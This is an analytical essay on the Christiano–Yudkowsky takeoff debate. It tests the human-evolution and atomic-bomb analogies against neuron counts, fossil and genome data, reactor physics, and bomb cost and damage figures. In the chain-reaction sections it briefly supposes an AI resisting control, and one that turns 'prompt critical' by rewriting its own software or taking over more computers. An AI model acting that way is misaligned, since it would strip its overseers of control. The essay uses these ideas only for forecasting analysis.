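Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky argued about the biology in September 2021. Cotra asked Yudkowsky what would change if the difference between chimpanzees and people turned out to be mostly brain size. He said that would be a pretty different world and would affect his views on takeoff. If our ancestors had simply added more of the same tissue and got predictable returns, intelligence would seem less strange and less dangerous.

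Christiano thought human brains differed from chimpanzee brains mostly in size, or more precisely in the number of neurons, especially in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Brain size had been growing at an accelerating rate in both primates and birds, and chimpanzees are very clever for animals, so he thought that whatever made people exceptional had probably begun before the human line split off. Cotra suggested that intelligence may not have mattered much for fitness, in which case bigger brains might simply have taken a few million years to evolve.

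Yudkowsky's main evidence for the role of algorithms came from large animals. An elephant's brain is three to four times as heavy as a human's, and extra synapses (connections between neurons) would use a much smaller share of an elephant's energy than of a human's. Elephants would also avoid the deaths that large heads cause in human childbirth. Large dinosaurs had a similar energy advantage much earlier. He argued that if more brain reliably produced more intelligence, these animals should have become intelligent first. He concluded that our ancestors must have had better algorithms, which made each added synapse more useful.

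Christiano replied that evolution often fails to do what is physically possible. Birds can be smart with small brains that use little energy, yet primates did not evolve such brains. He guessed that primates became intelligent only narrowly ahead of birds, and that if they had not, elephants would have done so within perhaps 100 million years and dinosaurs within hundreds of millions.

Cotra then noticed that Yudkowsky's evidence was about a different period. The absence of brilliant dinosaurs suggests that algorithms improved at some point between dinosaurs and humans, but not that they improved greatly after the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky agreed that his model did not require a major innovation in the later period in the same way. He expected 95 percent of what distinguishes hominins from dinosaurs to have been present in the common ancestor. He still thought that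 many genes affecting brain circuits had changed since then, though less firmly.

This concession weakens the missing-piece version of the argument, because if the important innovation was tens of millions of years old, chimpanzees had it too. The next day, according to the transcript *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Cotra asked why the corresponding step in AI could not be the invention of neural networks in the 1960s, or of backpropagation, the standard way to train them, in the 1980s: "Why put it in the future?" A reader answered on Yudkowsky's behalf that primate brains still did not scale very well, so the human line must have had further innovations, including the one that works for both handaxes and spaceships. This position is coherent, but elephants and dinosaurs are not evidence for it.

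Christiano also estimated how intelligent a human with a chimpanzee-sized brain would be. He extended the relationship between brain size and intelligence among people and got a score about four standard deviations below average, or an IQ of 40. He had expected chimpanzees to be far less intelligent than that. They did not seem to be, so he took the brain-size explanation more seriously.

He did not show his calculation, but one can roughly reconstruct it. Shulman put the correlation between brain volume and cognitive ability at 0.3 to 0.4. If brain volume has a standard deviation of about 10 percent, a brain one-third the normal size is 11 standard deviations smaller on a logarithmic scale (ln 3 / 0.1). Multiplying by a correlation of 0.36 gives a deficit of about 4 standard deviations in cognitive ability, or an IQ of about 40. On a linear scale, the brain is only 6.7 standard deviations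 smaller, which gives an IQ of about 64. Either way, the method extends a weak relationship far beyond the range in which anyone has observed it. Yudkowsky objected that people with an IQ of 40 have mostly suffered some kind of damage, so they are not scaled-down humans.

Shulman also cited a genetic correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and cognitive ability, so the genes affecting volume account for about 6 percent of the inherited variation in ability (0.24²). Most of the difference in ability between people must come from something else. He suggested candidates including harmful mutations, curiosity and a longer childhood. He thought these could be mapped onto the size, experience and reward functions of a neural network, but said the evidence was inconclusive.

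### What the neuron counts show

Since the 2000s, researchers have been able to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the nuclei, and the results undermine the elephant argument as Yudkowsky first made it. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) examined the brain of one adult male African elephant. It weighed 4.6 kilograms and had 257 billion neurons, three times the human average of 86 billion. But 97.5 percent were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The elephant's cortex had twice the mass of a human cortex but only a third as many neurons.

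| | Cortical neurons | All neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 16.3 billion | 86 billion |
| African elephant | 5.6 billion | 257 billion |

Estimates of the number of neurons in the human cortex vary between studies, and the review *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Even the lowest is nearly twice the elephant's count. The elephant's unusual cerebellum may be related to its trunk, which contains about 90,000 separate bundles of muscle fibres, according to *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants*.

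Whales seemed to be a harder case because Shulman mentioned that blue whales come close to the human number of neurons, and an earlier study had estimated 12.8 billion neurons in the cortex of a minke whale. A recount in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025) found only 3.2 billion, in a cortex about twice as heavy as a human's.

There is less evidence on chimpanzees. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* reports 658 to 695 million neurons for the primary visual cortex alone. A count of one hemisphere of one animal's cortex found about 3.7 billion, which implies about 7.4 billion for the whole cortex. This is slightly less than half the human average but more than the elephant's count, although a chimpanzee's brain is only about a tenth as heavy as an elephant's. Ranking these species by cortical neurons puts them in roughly the order of ability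 that Christiano's explanation predicts, but so few species cannot establish that neurons are the cause.

Shulman attributed the difference to how tightly different animals pack their neurons. In rodents, brain mass grows with the number of neurons to the power 1.6, and in primates to the power 1.1. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is therefore 40 times as heavy, while a primate brain is only 13 times as heavy. Shulman regarded this as evidence that primates benefited from a hardware innovation. A compact brain also has shorter connections, so signals cross it faster.

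Yudkowsky could still ask why elephants never evolved more cortical neurons. Shulman answered that elephants have less use for intelligence. Among people, the correlation between intelligence and job performance is above 0.6 for scientists and doctors and about 0.2 for simple manual work. If the correlation were 0.05 to 0.1 for an animal without hands, extra intelligence would be worth four to ten times less.

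However, an elephant can also meet a brain's energy needs more easily. It weighs about 40 times as much as a person, and energy use rises with roughly the two-thirds or three-quarters power of weight, so it uses 12 to 16 times as much energy. The 20 watts that a human brain needs would be a smaller share of that. On these numbers, a bigger brain should have been somewhat more worthwhile for elephants than for us. Neuron size probably changes this calculation, since Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimate that neurons in the elephant's cortex are 10 to 40 times the size of those in other mammals. Shulman said that he had started with the same worry as Yudkowsky and that the explanations were still not fully satisfying.

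### Fossils, genes and genomes

Yudkowsky also thought that if brain size were the main difference, evolution would have produced humans faster. Cotra looked for a calculation to support this and found only qualitative statements. A rough calculation can start from fossil skulls, which show that our ancestors' brains were about 400 to 500 cubic centimetres, similar to a chimpanzee's, until some time after 3 million years ago. The average is now about 1,350. If the tripling took 2.5 million years, or 100,000 generations of 25 years, and amounted to 11 standard deviations, brains grew by about one ten-thousandth of a standard deviation per generation. Animal breeders can change a trait about a thousand times faster.

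Evolution could therefore have enlarged the brain far more quickly if nothing had stood in the way. Cotra's explanation predicts the slow pace, because weak selection takes a long time. The pace also fits Yudkowsky's explanation if each increase in size had to wait for new circuitry. Skulls record a brain's volume but not its wiring, so we cannot use them to decide which explanation is right. They do show that brains of intermediate size existed for over two million years, which a comparison between living chimpanzees and living people leaves out.

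Yudkowsky thought that dated mutations in brain genes could show that selection had favoured something other than brain size. He said he would make finding such evidence a much higher priority if it would substantially change the views of effective altruists. Geneticists have found several genes unique to the human line that affect the size of the cortex. The best known, ARHGAP11B, began as an incomplete copy of an older gene, and a change of a single DNA letter gave it its present function. When researchers in Dresden put it into mouse embryos, cells that produce neurons multiplied, and in some cases the normally smooth mouse cortex developed folds. This very small genetic change had a large effect, as Yudkowsky's argument requires, but the effect was to produce more neurons, which is Christiano's explanation, and it does not show that people needed a new algorithm.

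Comparing whole genomes settles less than either side might hope. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ by a little over 1 percent where the sequences line up, which is still more than 30 million differences in a genome of 3 billion letters. The 1 percent figure also left out the most repetitive regions, which earlier sequencing could not read. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, sequenced these regions in six ape species and found new gene families in stretches of DNA that only one lineage had duplicated. They also found that 12.5 to 27.3 percent of an ape genome does not align one-to-one with another's, depending on the species compared.

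Most of these differences probably have no effect on the brain, so the larger figure doesn't mean that chimpanzees' minds are less like ours. But it makes it harder to argue from the genomes' similarity that evolution had only a few changes available. Yudkowsky's claim that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of human "brain tech" was not a measurement of DNA, and nobody knows how to count brain tech.

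### The cultural explanation

Both the size and the algorithm explanations assume that individual people are much more intelligent than individual chimpanzees. Another view is that much of the difference comes from what people learn from one another. In tests, young children do far better than chimpanzees at social learning, such as imitation, but only slightly better, if at all, at remembering things or understanding how objects behave. Human brains reached about their modern size a few hundred thousand years ago, but most of our power over the planet has come since farming began about 10,000 years ago.

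Shulman had persuaded Christiano that even a whole planet of chimpanzees would not have gone to space, but Christiano thought this had more to do with domesticity and culture than with intelligence.

One objection to the cultural explanation is that people acquired general reasoning and cumulative culture at about the same time, which would be an odd coincidence if only culture mattered. Individual scientists and inventors have also made contributions far out of proportion to what they learned from others. The two explanations can support each other, since a bigger brain is more useful when there is more to learn.

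If culture made most of the difference, the example favours gradualists. Our ancestors were under little selection pressure to learn better until there was knowledge worth learning, and they could not accumulate knowledge until they learned well. Once both were in place, each increased the other. This problem does not arise for language models, because their training data include the written record of human culture from the beginning. Each generation of models has used this record better, and the record stays much the same until AI systems add to it.

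An AI that learns by itself after training might still resemble the human case. Some proponents of discontinuity argue that evolution created human learning, which is much faster than evolution, and that AI training could similarly create something inside a model that improves faster than the training does. Pope rejects the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, partly because genes do not carry what an animal learns in its lifetime, so before culture each generation had to start again. Training stores what a network learns in the network itself, and developers can copy it into the next system. This leaves fewer unrealized gains for a new kind of learning to capture.

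### How much carries over to AI

Yudkowsky proposed a test that people could apply before AGI arrives. If systems built like GPT stopped improving and needed a new architecture instead of more layers, that would suggest that humans differ in kind from their common ancestor with chimpanzees. Christiano thought this test would be too easy to meet, since even the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had involved small design changes. He would accept that the human line had acquired something as important as the switch from LSTMs to Transformers if Yudkowsky accepted about ten similar changes further back. Yudkowsky asked whether their views would differ if there had been 27 such changes since the split and 243 before it. Christiano thought 27 implausibly many, but apparently those numbers would not distinguish their views.

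With 27 changes in 7 million years, there would have been one large innovation about every 260,000 years and no single missing piece. On either man's account, biology gives little support to the idea that one last component turned an ape into a person. It is better evidence that many improvements, none decisive by itself, can add up to an enormous difference in power.

Even if human ability rose smoothly, its impact would not have appeared to. Yudkowsky argued that an observer 5 million or 1 million years ago would have dismissed the idea that brains could outdo evolution. Even 20,000 years ago, the observer could have pointed out that people still ate only what their surroundings provided, and that a handaxe was unimpressive compared with a liver or a wasp's sting. Christiano thought the signs were obvious by then, because brains had been growing at an extraordinary rate for millions of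 years and culture for hundreds of thousands. Both descriptions are accurate, since an observer would have had a long warning from measuring brains or tools but very little from measuring the effect on the planet.

AI could follow the same pattern as human evolution if weaker systems improve steadily but achieve nothing important until late. Ngo gave a good reason to expect otherwise. An animal has to be good at everything it needs to survive, so half of a new ability may be worth nothing to it. An AI system can be useful while lacking most human abilities, because people can do the parts of the job it can't.

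## Whether the atomic bomb was a discontinuity

The atomic bomb is the clearest of the missing-piece cases because physicists can state exactly what must change before a piece of uranium explodes, whereas nobody can say which change, if any, turned apes into humans. It was also the largest of the ten jumps that passed AI Impacts' strictest test, and Christiano had named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his argument.

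### The arithmetic of a chain reaction

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, two or three more neutrons fly out. Some escape from the uranium, other atoms absorb some, and the rest split more nuclei. *Criticality* is the point at which k, the average number of new fissions per fission, equals 1. After n generations, the size of a chain changes by a factor of kⁿ. Over 10,000 generations, a chain shrinks to about 0.00005 of its starting size if k is 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold if k is 1.001. A 0.2 percent difference in k therefore changes the result by a factor of nearly 500 million.

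Yudkowsky's model of self-improvement has the same form. A generation is one round of AI improving AI, and k is the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. He called the comparison inexact when he first drew it, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky 2008), because a reactor repeats the same event while an AI must find a new improvement each time. In 2013, he added that an AI might resist control, while a heap of uranium bricks does not try to push the control rod back out.

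The calculation leaves out how long a generation lasts. At k = 1.001, doubling takes 693 generations, which is 58 years if each round of improvement takes a month and 29 days if each takes an hour. So the contrast between 0.999 and 1.001 does not by itself support Yudkowsky's guess that mediocre self-improvement might come only a month before great self-improvement. That would require very short generations, or a k that rises well above 1 soon after crossing it.

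The model also describes what happens below the threshold, which supports the gradualists' case. If an outside source adds S neutrons in every generation, the total settles at S/(1 − k), which is twice the outside supply at k = 0.5, ten times at 0.9 and a hundred times at 0.99. In AI research, the outside source is human researchers. In his published 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano's milestone was an AI that makes people and AI together twice as good at further AI progress. That corresponds to k = 0.5 in this model, well below the threshold. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* likewise uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range, from people doing almost all the work to AI doing most of it.

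If k rises slowly, people will see research speed up twofold and then tenfold before it runs away. If one new design takes k from 0.3 to 2, they will see almost no speedup beforehand. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the dispute is about how k will change.

### The approach to the first reactor

Enrico Fermi's team produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942, in a rackets court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. The reactor was a pile of graphite and uranium. According to OSTI's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, the government was already arranging to build full-size reactors for making plutonium, and Fermi hoped to use the pile to settle basic questions about their design.

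The team had been working towards it for years. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chicago Pile-1* (2016) dates the first experiments, at Columbia University, to 1939. According to ChemTeam's *The First Atomic File*, work on lattices of uranium and graphite began there in July 1941 and moved to Chicago early in 1942. These test piles were too small to sustain a reaction, but the physicists could measure how neutrons spread through them and work out what k would be in an infinitely large pile of the same material. The first Columbia lattice gave only 0.87, so a pile of that material could not have worked at any size. Purer materials raised the figure. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official history, gives 1.07 for the uranium metal at the centre of the Chicago pile, and 1.04 and 1.03 for the two main uranium oxide lattices around it, which differed only in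 their grade of graphite.

A real pile loses neutrons through its surface, so its k is lower than that of an infinite pile. As a pile grows, its volume increases faster than its surface and k rises towards the infinite pile's value. The size at which k reaches 1 is the critical size. The formula S/(1 − k) lets builders predict this size, because uranium constantly emits a few neutrons of its own. As they add layers, the neutron count climbs and its reciprocal falls, and extending a plot of the reciprocal to zero shows which layer will make the pile critical. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes the measurements that Fermi's team made during construction. The builders had planned a sphere but found that they would reach the critical size early, so they left the top flat.

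Fermi calculated that the threshold lay between layers 56 and 57. Days before the test, he could predict it "almost to the exact brick", according to Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success*. The government was confident enough in the theory to negotiate with the chemical company DuPont for a $350 million plutonium plant before any reactor had run.

On the day, with layer 57 in place, the team withdrew all but one of the control rods, which were wooden strips covered in neutron-absorbing cadmium. They pulled the last rod out in steps, and after each step the count rose and levelled off where Fermi had predicted. At 11:30 a.m. an automatic safety rod crashed into the pile, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the last rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the count would keep rising. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, an increase of about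 16,000-fold.

The value of k in the Chicago pile was 1.0006, and the reaction grew slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons from fission are *delayed*, coming out seconds later when the fragments decay. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. The reaction could therefore grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons came out. Yudkowsky calculated that with a k of 1.0006 from *prompt* neutrons alone, the ones that come out at once, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. People could control the reaction by hand above criticality, but only while k exceeded 1 by less than about 0.6 percent.

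He applied the same distinction to AI. An AI whose improvements depend on new chip factories would be like a reactor waiting for delayed neutrons, while one that could improve by rewriting its own software or taking over more computers would be "prompt critical".

The Chicago pile offers some support to both sides. Output did have a threshold, and someone who reasoned that 57 layers should behave much like 56 would have been badly wrong. As Yudkowsky said in 2021, there was a pile that was almost but not quite critical "one hour earlier". But the builders had watched the multiplication factor rise for over a year and knew where it would cross 1. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 post argued that Fermi's success favoured having a theory, and that Yudkowsky offered only a warning that other people's theories might fail. Another reader agreed that Yudkowsky had not yet produced a model with numbers,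 but thought the same of Hanson, who was drawing a line through several loosely similar events. Yudkowsky later conceded part of this, writing that nobody understood the space of cognitive algorithms well enough to make predictions as exact as Fermi's.

Crossing the threshold had no immediate effect outside the room. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History puts the pile's output at half a watt on the first day and 200 watts at most. A reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, ran at about a million watts a year later, and by early 1945 the first plutonium reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, had reached 250 million watts. Reactors therefore followed Korzekwa's usual pattern of a nearly useless first version followed by very fast improvement. The bomb depended on the same threshold but was devastating in its first use, so the threshold alone cannot explain the jump.

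### From fission to Hiroshima

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, found the evidence for fission in December 1938. Within months, physicists in several countries had shown that fission releases extra neutrons, so a chain reaction was possible. A bomb still looked unlikely. Leo Szilard, who had thought of the chain reaction in 1933, later recalled that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at about 10 percent.

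Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, changed the forecast by considering a bomb made of pure uranium-235, the rare form that makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium. In a memorandum of March 1940, they estimated a critical mass of about 600 grams and thought a five-kilogram bomb would equal several thousand tons of dynamite. They were right that a bomb could be small enough to carry and far more powerful than any existing one. But their critical mass was far too low, since a bare sphere of uranium-235 needs about 50 kilograms. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima held about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium.

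In 1941, the British government's MAUD committee confirmed that a bomb was feasible and predicted a yield of 1,800 tons of TNT. The United States took over most of the work, and the army's Manhattan Project began in 1942. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* notes that nine-tenths of the project's cost went on factories and producing fissile material. In 1944, the laboratory at Los Alamos found that the simple design, firing one piece of metal into another, would not work with plutonium, so it had to invent a way to crush a plutonium sphere with explosives. The first test took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The bombs fell on Hiroshima on 6 August and on Nagasaki three days later. Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2026) gives their yields as 15,000 and 21,000 tons of TNT.

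This history does not fit the simplest version of the missing-piece story, in which nearly everything is ready and one insight completes it. The key insight came in 1940, five years before the bomb, and Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all had physicists working on the problem. Britain had the idea first but could not afford to build the bomb. The last piece was tens of kilograms of rare metal, which factories made gradually, and an explosion was possible only once there was enough.

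Whether the atomic bomb had precursors depends on what a precursor must share with it. The test piles and reactors used the same chain reaction but were not weapons. The closest thing to a small nuclear explosion was an experiment at Los Alamos in early 1945, in which Frisch's group dropped a slug of uranium compound through a hole in a nearly critical assembly. For a small fraction of a second, the assembly was above the critical threshold on prompt neutrons alone, and it released a burst of heat but no blast. The only earlier devices that did part of the atomic bomb's job were ordinary bombs, which used no nuclear chain reaction. In this debate, a precursor has meant a weaker but already useful version of a technology, and by that definition Yudkowsky is right that the atomic bomb had none.

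The bomb's builders predicted the threshold much better than the yield. Before the New Mexico test, scientists at Los Alamos bet on the yield, with guesses ranging from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that the designers of a thermonuclear bomb tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954 expected 6 million tons and got 15 million.

### Energy per kilogram

AI Impacts measured explosives by the weight of TNT that would match one kilogram of each, known as the *relative effectiveness factor*. One can follow its calculation roughly by hand. Gunpowder, the earliest explosive, has a factor of about 0.5, and hexanitrobenzene, the best chemical explosive before 1945, about 1.8. The record had therefore risen 3.6-fold in some 1,140 years. Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, weighed about 4.7 tonnes and had a factor of about 4,500, which is 2,500 times the previous best. On an exponential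 trend, the time needed for a gain is proportional to its logarithm:

1,140 × ln 2,500 / ln 3.6 ≈ 7,000 years

AI Impacts also reports a jump of about 7,000 years, up from the 6,000 or so that Discover had quoted from its earlier work. The figure is still more than 3,000 years if the earlier trend is assumed to be linear, or if gunpowder is left out. The estimate slightly understates the jump, because the bomb's weight includes its casing while the chemical figures cover only the explosive. But the number of years depends mostly on how flat the earlier trend was, so the ratio of 2,500 is more informative.

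AI Impacts attributes the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, not to the chain reaction. In the table of fuels in Grace's 2015 post for AI Impacts, the best chemical fuel, compressed hydrogen, stores 142 megajoules per kilogram. The weakest nuclear source, decaying tritium, releases about 584,000, and uranium in a breeder reactor releases about 81 million. Since the table has nothing in between, even a very wasteful nuclear bomb would beat any chemical one. In the Hiroshima bomb, less than one of the 64 kilograms of uranium fissioned.

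Grace noticed that a new technology can have much greater potential than the old one without causing a sudden jump in performance. Cars with jet engines can go much faster than cars with piston engines, yet the first jet car to take the speed record was only slightly faster than its rivals. She argued that the first nuclear weapon could not have been a similarly small improvement, because a device that is too small or loses too many neutrons cannot sustain a chain reaction.

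A reader objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. A bomb made from low-grade plutonium blows itself apart early and yields less than a thousand tons of TNT, and the American Davy Crockett of the 1960s yielded only about 10 tons. Another reader thought Grace had meant energy per kilogram, and by that measure the objection fails, because the Davy Crockett's warhead weighed about 23 kilograms and still released more than 400 times as much energy as its weight in TNT. The second reader also asked whether a weak bomb would have been much easier for the United States to make, which seems the more important point. A small yield still requires nearly a critical mass of metal, and the metal was most of the cost. Christiano similarly argued in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that making a nuclear weapon weaker or less reliable doesn't make it cheaper.

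### Cost

By cost, the bomb was much less remarkable. AI Impacts estimated the price of each ton of explosive power in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, around 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, around 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, including the whole project | $111,000 |
| American plan of 2013 for 3,000 weapons | $400 |

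The third row relies on an anecdote. Just before take-off for Nagasaki, an admiral asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, what his bomb had cost, and Sweeney said about $25 million. The fourth row divides a project cost of $20 billion by the nine bombs that the United States had built by the end of its tests in mid-1946, at about 20,000 tons each. The comparison also favours the ordinary explosives, since it leaves out the cost of turning them into bombs. AI Impacts had too little data to measure a jump in either direction, but concluded that a surprising gain in cost-effectiveness was unlikely.

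Explosive power is a poor guide to a bomb's value because nobody buys bombs for their energy, so Christiano compared cost per death instead. He used a thesis's estimate that firebombing cost £5,000 per death, which he guessed was about $10,000, and assumed that each atomic bomb killed 100,000 people. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, according to Atomic Archive's *The First Pile*. Spread over the two bombs used in the war, that is $10,000 per death, the same as firebombing. A hundred more bombs at $25 million each would bring the total to $4.5 billion and the cost per death to about $450. This agrees with Christiano's claim that atomic bombs were about ten times cheaper by 1950, when the stockpile had passed 100.

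The result depends heavily on the figure for firebombing. The largest raid on Tokyo killed about 100,000 people, and the Americans lost 14 bombers. At roughly $640,000 each, the bombers cost about $90 per death. Even including bombs, fuel and crews, that raid was probably cheaper per death than the Manhattan Project's first two bombs, and perhaps cheaper than a third would have been. Tokyo is an extreme case because Japanese cities were exceptionally vulnerable to fire, but the atomic bombs were dropped on the same country in the same year.

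Grace offered an explanation for why the first atomic bombs were only about as cost-effective as other weapons. The bombs may have had the potential to be very cheap, but in wartime the United States was willing to pay a great deal to get them sooner, up to the point where that advantage disappeared. If so, the cost comparison reflects how badly the United States wanted the bomb more than how far the technology had jumped.

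### Damage

The raid on Tokyo on the night of 9–10 March 1945 allows a direct comparison. Estimates of the death toll vary widely, so the table gives round figures.

| Raid | Bombers that dropped weapons | Square miles destroyed | Deaths by the end of 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, 9–10 March | 279 | 16 | 100,000 |
| Hiroshima, 6 August | 1 | 4.7 | 140,000 |
| Nagasaki, 9 August | 1 | Under 2 | 70,000 |

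The atomic bombs did not stand out in damage per raid. Firebombing had killed about 37,000 people in Hamburg in July 1943 and then far more in Tokyo, so there was a clear precedent for destroying a city in one night. By August 1945, American bombers had burned more than 60 Japanese cities.

The atomic bomb brought an enormous jump in damage per aircraft. The Hiroshima bomber destroyed about 80 times the area that the average bomber over Tokyo did. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey later estimated that doing the same damage with ordinary bombs would have taken 220 bombers carrying 2,100 tons at Hiroshima and 125 bombers carrying 1,200 tons at Nagasaki.

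The survey's figures also show that the energy measure exaggerates the bomb's effect, since an explosion equal to 15,000 tons of TNT did only as much damage as 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs. A single large explosion wastes most of its energy on the middle of the target. The radius of a blast grows with the cube root of its energy, so the area grows with the two-thirds power, and one 15,000-ton explosion flattens only about a twenty-fifth of the area that 15,000 well-spread one-ton explosions would. Our World in Data allows for this by counting small warheads as relatively more destructive than large ones. Per ton carried by a bomber, the early atomic bombs did 200 to 450 times as much damage as ordinary bombs. That is still a huge step, but well below the factor of 2,500 obtained by comparing energy.

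A reader of Christiano's post preferred to measure the time needed to destroy a target, since military planners think in missions rather than dollars. Ordinary bombing could destroy a country's cities over a campaign of months, while an air force with enough atomic bombs could do it in a day, but in 1945 nobody had enough. This shortage is also why readers disagreed about Christiano's belief that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons amounts to a decisive strategic advantage. The United States had a lead of almost exactly four years, from July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, and did not use it to dominate the Soviet Union. One reader thought it could have done so and chose not to. Others replied that it had barely a dozen bombs as late as 1948, many of them unusable, and that the bombers carrying them were easy targets for new jet fighters. Another reader argued that being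 given a four-year lead in tanks, aircraft or code-breaking would also have decided the war, so such a lead does not set nuclear weapons apart.

### The exchange of 2021

Yudkowsky brought up the bomb on 14 September 2021, while commenting on Christiano's essay. After repeating his point that Bitcoin had no slightly weaker predecessor, he added "let alone a preatomic bomb". In a longer discussion with colleagues a week later, Christiano said he was predicting that AI would be like computers, aircraft, cars, solar panels "or basically anything else", and that Yudkowsky was predicting it would be like nuclear weapons. He asked for an example of any other technology with such a discontinuous impact.

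Yudkowsky replied that he could just as easily point to the Wright brothers' aeroplane. He then asked sarcastically whether Christiano would like to dismiss the bomb too, since it arguably did not change the outcome of the war or do much that large numbers of conventional weapons couldn't. He added that somebody could surely draw a graph that made the bomb look like business as usual, especially by counting destruction per dollar across the whole industry instead of destruction per bomb.

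Christiano did not take up the offer. He accepted that the bomb was further along the spectrum than almost anything else, and had earlier called it the "outer limit" of what looked plausible for AI, a case in which someone can spend $100 billion for a chance at a decisive advantage. But he thought it was much less extreme than what Yudkowsky expected. He said the bomb had taken years and tens of billions of dollars to build, and would have needed a few more years and tens of billions more to significantly improve destruction or deterrence per dollar. He also thought it was no coincidence that the country that built it was "practically outspending the whole rest of the world" on weapons. He then corrected himself, saying that the United States accounted for only about 35 percent of global munitions spending and that the Manhattan Project took a couple of percent of total munitions spending.

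His corrected figures are about right. According to the economist Raymond Goldsmith's 1946 estimates, the United States produced a little over 40 percent of the main belligerents' combat munitions from 1942 to 1944, and somewhat under 40 percent from 1939 to 1944. American munitions production from mid-1940 to mid-1945 came to about $185 billion, so the project's $2 billion was about 1 percent of the total, or nearer 2 percent on Goldsmith's narrower definition. In today's money the project cost $20 billion to $30 billion. Grace's 2015 post puts the cost at "nominal $19Bn", or roughly 1 percent of American output in 1943. Output that year was about $200 billion, so the percentage is correct and the dollar figure must already be adjusted for inflation.

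The Manhattan Project cost 1 or 2 percent of the US munitions budget, which is strong evidence that a small group could not have built the bomb without its own government noticing. It is weaker evidence that the builder had to be the biggest spender. The Soviet Union, with a far smaller economy than the United States, built a bomb by 1949, though it had help from spies and knew that it could be done.

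Yudkowsky also said that Japan was bluffed into believing the United States could drop an atomic bomb every week. The production schedule partly supports this. After Nagasaki, no third bomb was ready to use. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told the army's chief of staff on 10 August that the next would be ready for delivery after 17 or 18 August. Three days later, one of his officers told the planners to expect as many as seven by the end of October, or about one every eleven days. The threat therefore exaggerated the rate by about half, but the United States would have carried it out given another few months. Production slowed after the surrender, so only nine bombs had been built by mid-1946, including the five already exploded.

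The exaggeration also came from a captured American fighter pilot, who knew nothing about the project but told his interrogators under torture that there were a hundred bombs. Japan's war minister repeated the number to the cabinet on 9 August. The Soviet Union had declared war on Japan the day before, and historians still disagree about which event did more to bring about the surrender. Both Yudkowsky's claim that the bomb made little difference and the opposite claim are defensible.

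His main complaint, that somebody can always find a smooth graph, is partly right. AI Impacts' cost comparison is very nearly the graph he described, and Christiano had used similar figures in his post. But neither used it to deny the jump in explosive power. AI Impacts published the cost comparison and the jump on one page, and Christiano wrote that the arguments for a nuclear jump were much stronger than those for any other technology. Choosing a measure is a problem only if people do it after seeing the result. In 1939, a finance minister would have asked about cost, and a general defending a city would have asked how many bombers he could safely let through. They would have reached opposite but correct conclusions about the bomb.

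Yudkowsky then said that if AGI were "just like nuclear weapons" he would worry about it no more than he worried about them, but he expected it to be different. Christiano agreed that this was Yudkowsky's view and complained that it came with no short-term predictions.

### What carries over to AI

The first nuclear weapon had to be a jump in energy per kilogram because physics offered nothing between chemical and nuclear explosives, and because a weak bomb cost almost as much as a strong one. The AI equivalent of the first reason would be a gap between kinds of thinking, with no useful intermediate kind. Yudkowsky believes that human evolution is evidence of such a gap, but that evidence is disputed. The second reason does not hold for today's methods, since someone with a tenth of the money can train a smaller model that is worse but still works. A language model developer is never in the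 position of having 40 kilograms of uranium and needing 50. A proponent of a nuclear-style jump would have to argue that the threshold lies somewhere else, for example in self-improvement, where a slightly worse system might gain nothing from improving itself.

On cost, the bomb's history is close to what Christiano expects of AI. It started at about the same price as the alternative, or well above it, and became about ten times cheaper within five years. An AI that followed this path would at first cost about as much as the human workers it matched, then spread as it got cheaper, which would give several years of visible economic change. But Grace's explanation is a reason to be cautious about taking comfort from this. If competitors are racing, they will pay almost anything to be early, so the first systems will look like poor value however large the advance behind them.

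Measured by damage, the bomb seems to have come with the least warning. Secrecy kept the public ignorant of the work, although a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, guessed in 1942 that something was happening because American and British papers on fission had stopped appearing. Slow manufacture limited the bomb's effect after 1945, and a reader of Christiano's post thought this made it a bad analogy for AI, since software is trivial to mass-produce once it exists. This difference could make AI more abrupt than the bomb, because enough computers to train a powerful system would normally be enough to run many copies of it at once, without a long wait to build a stockpile.

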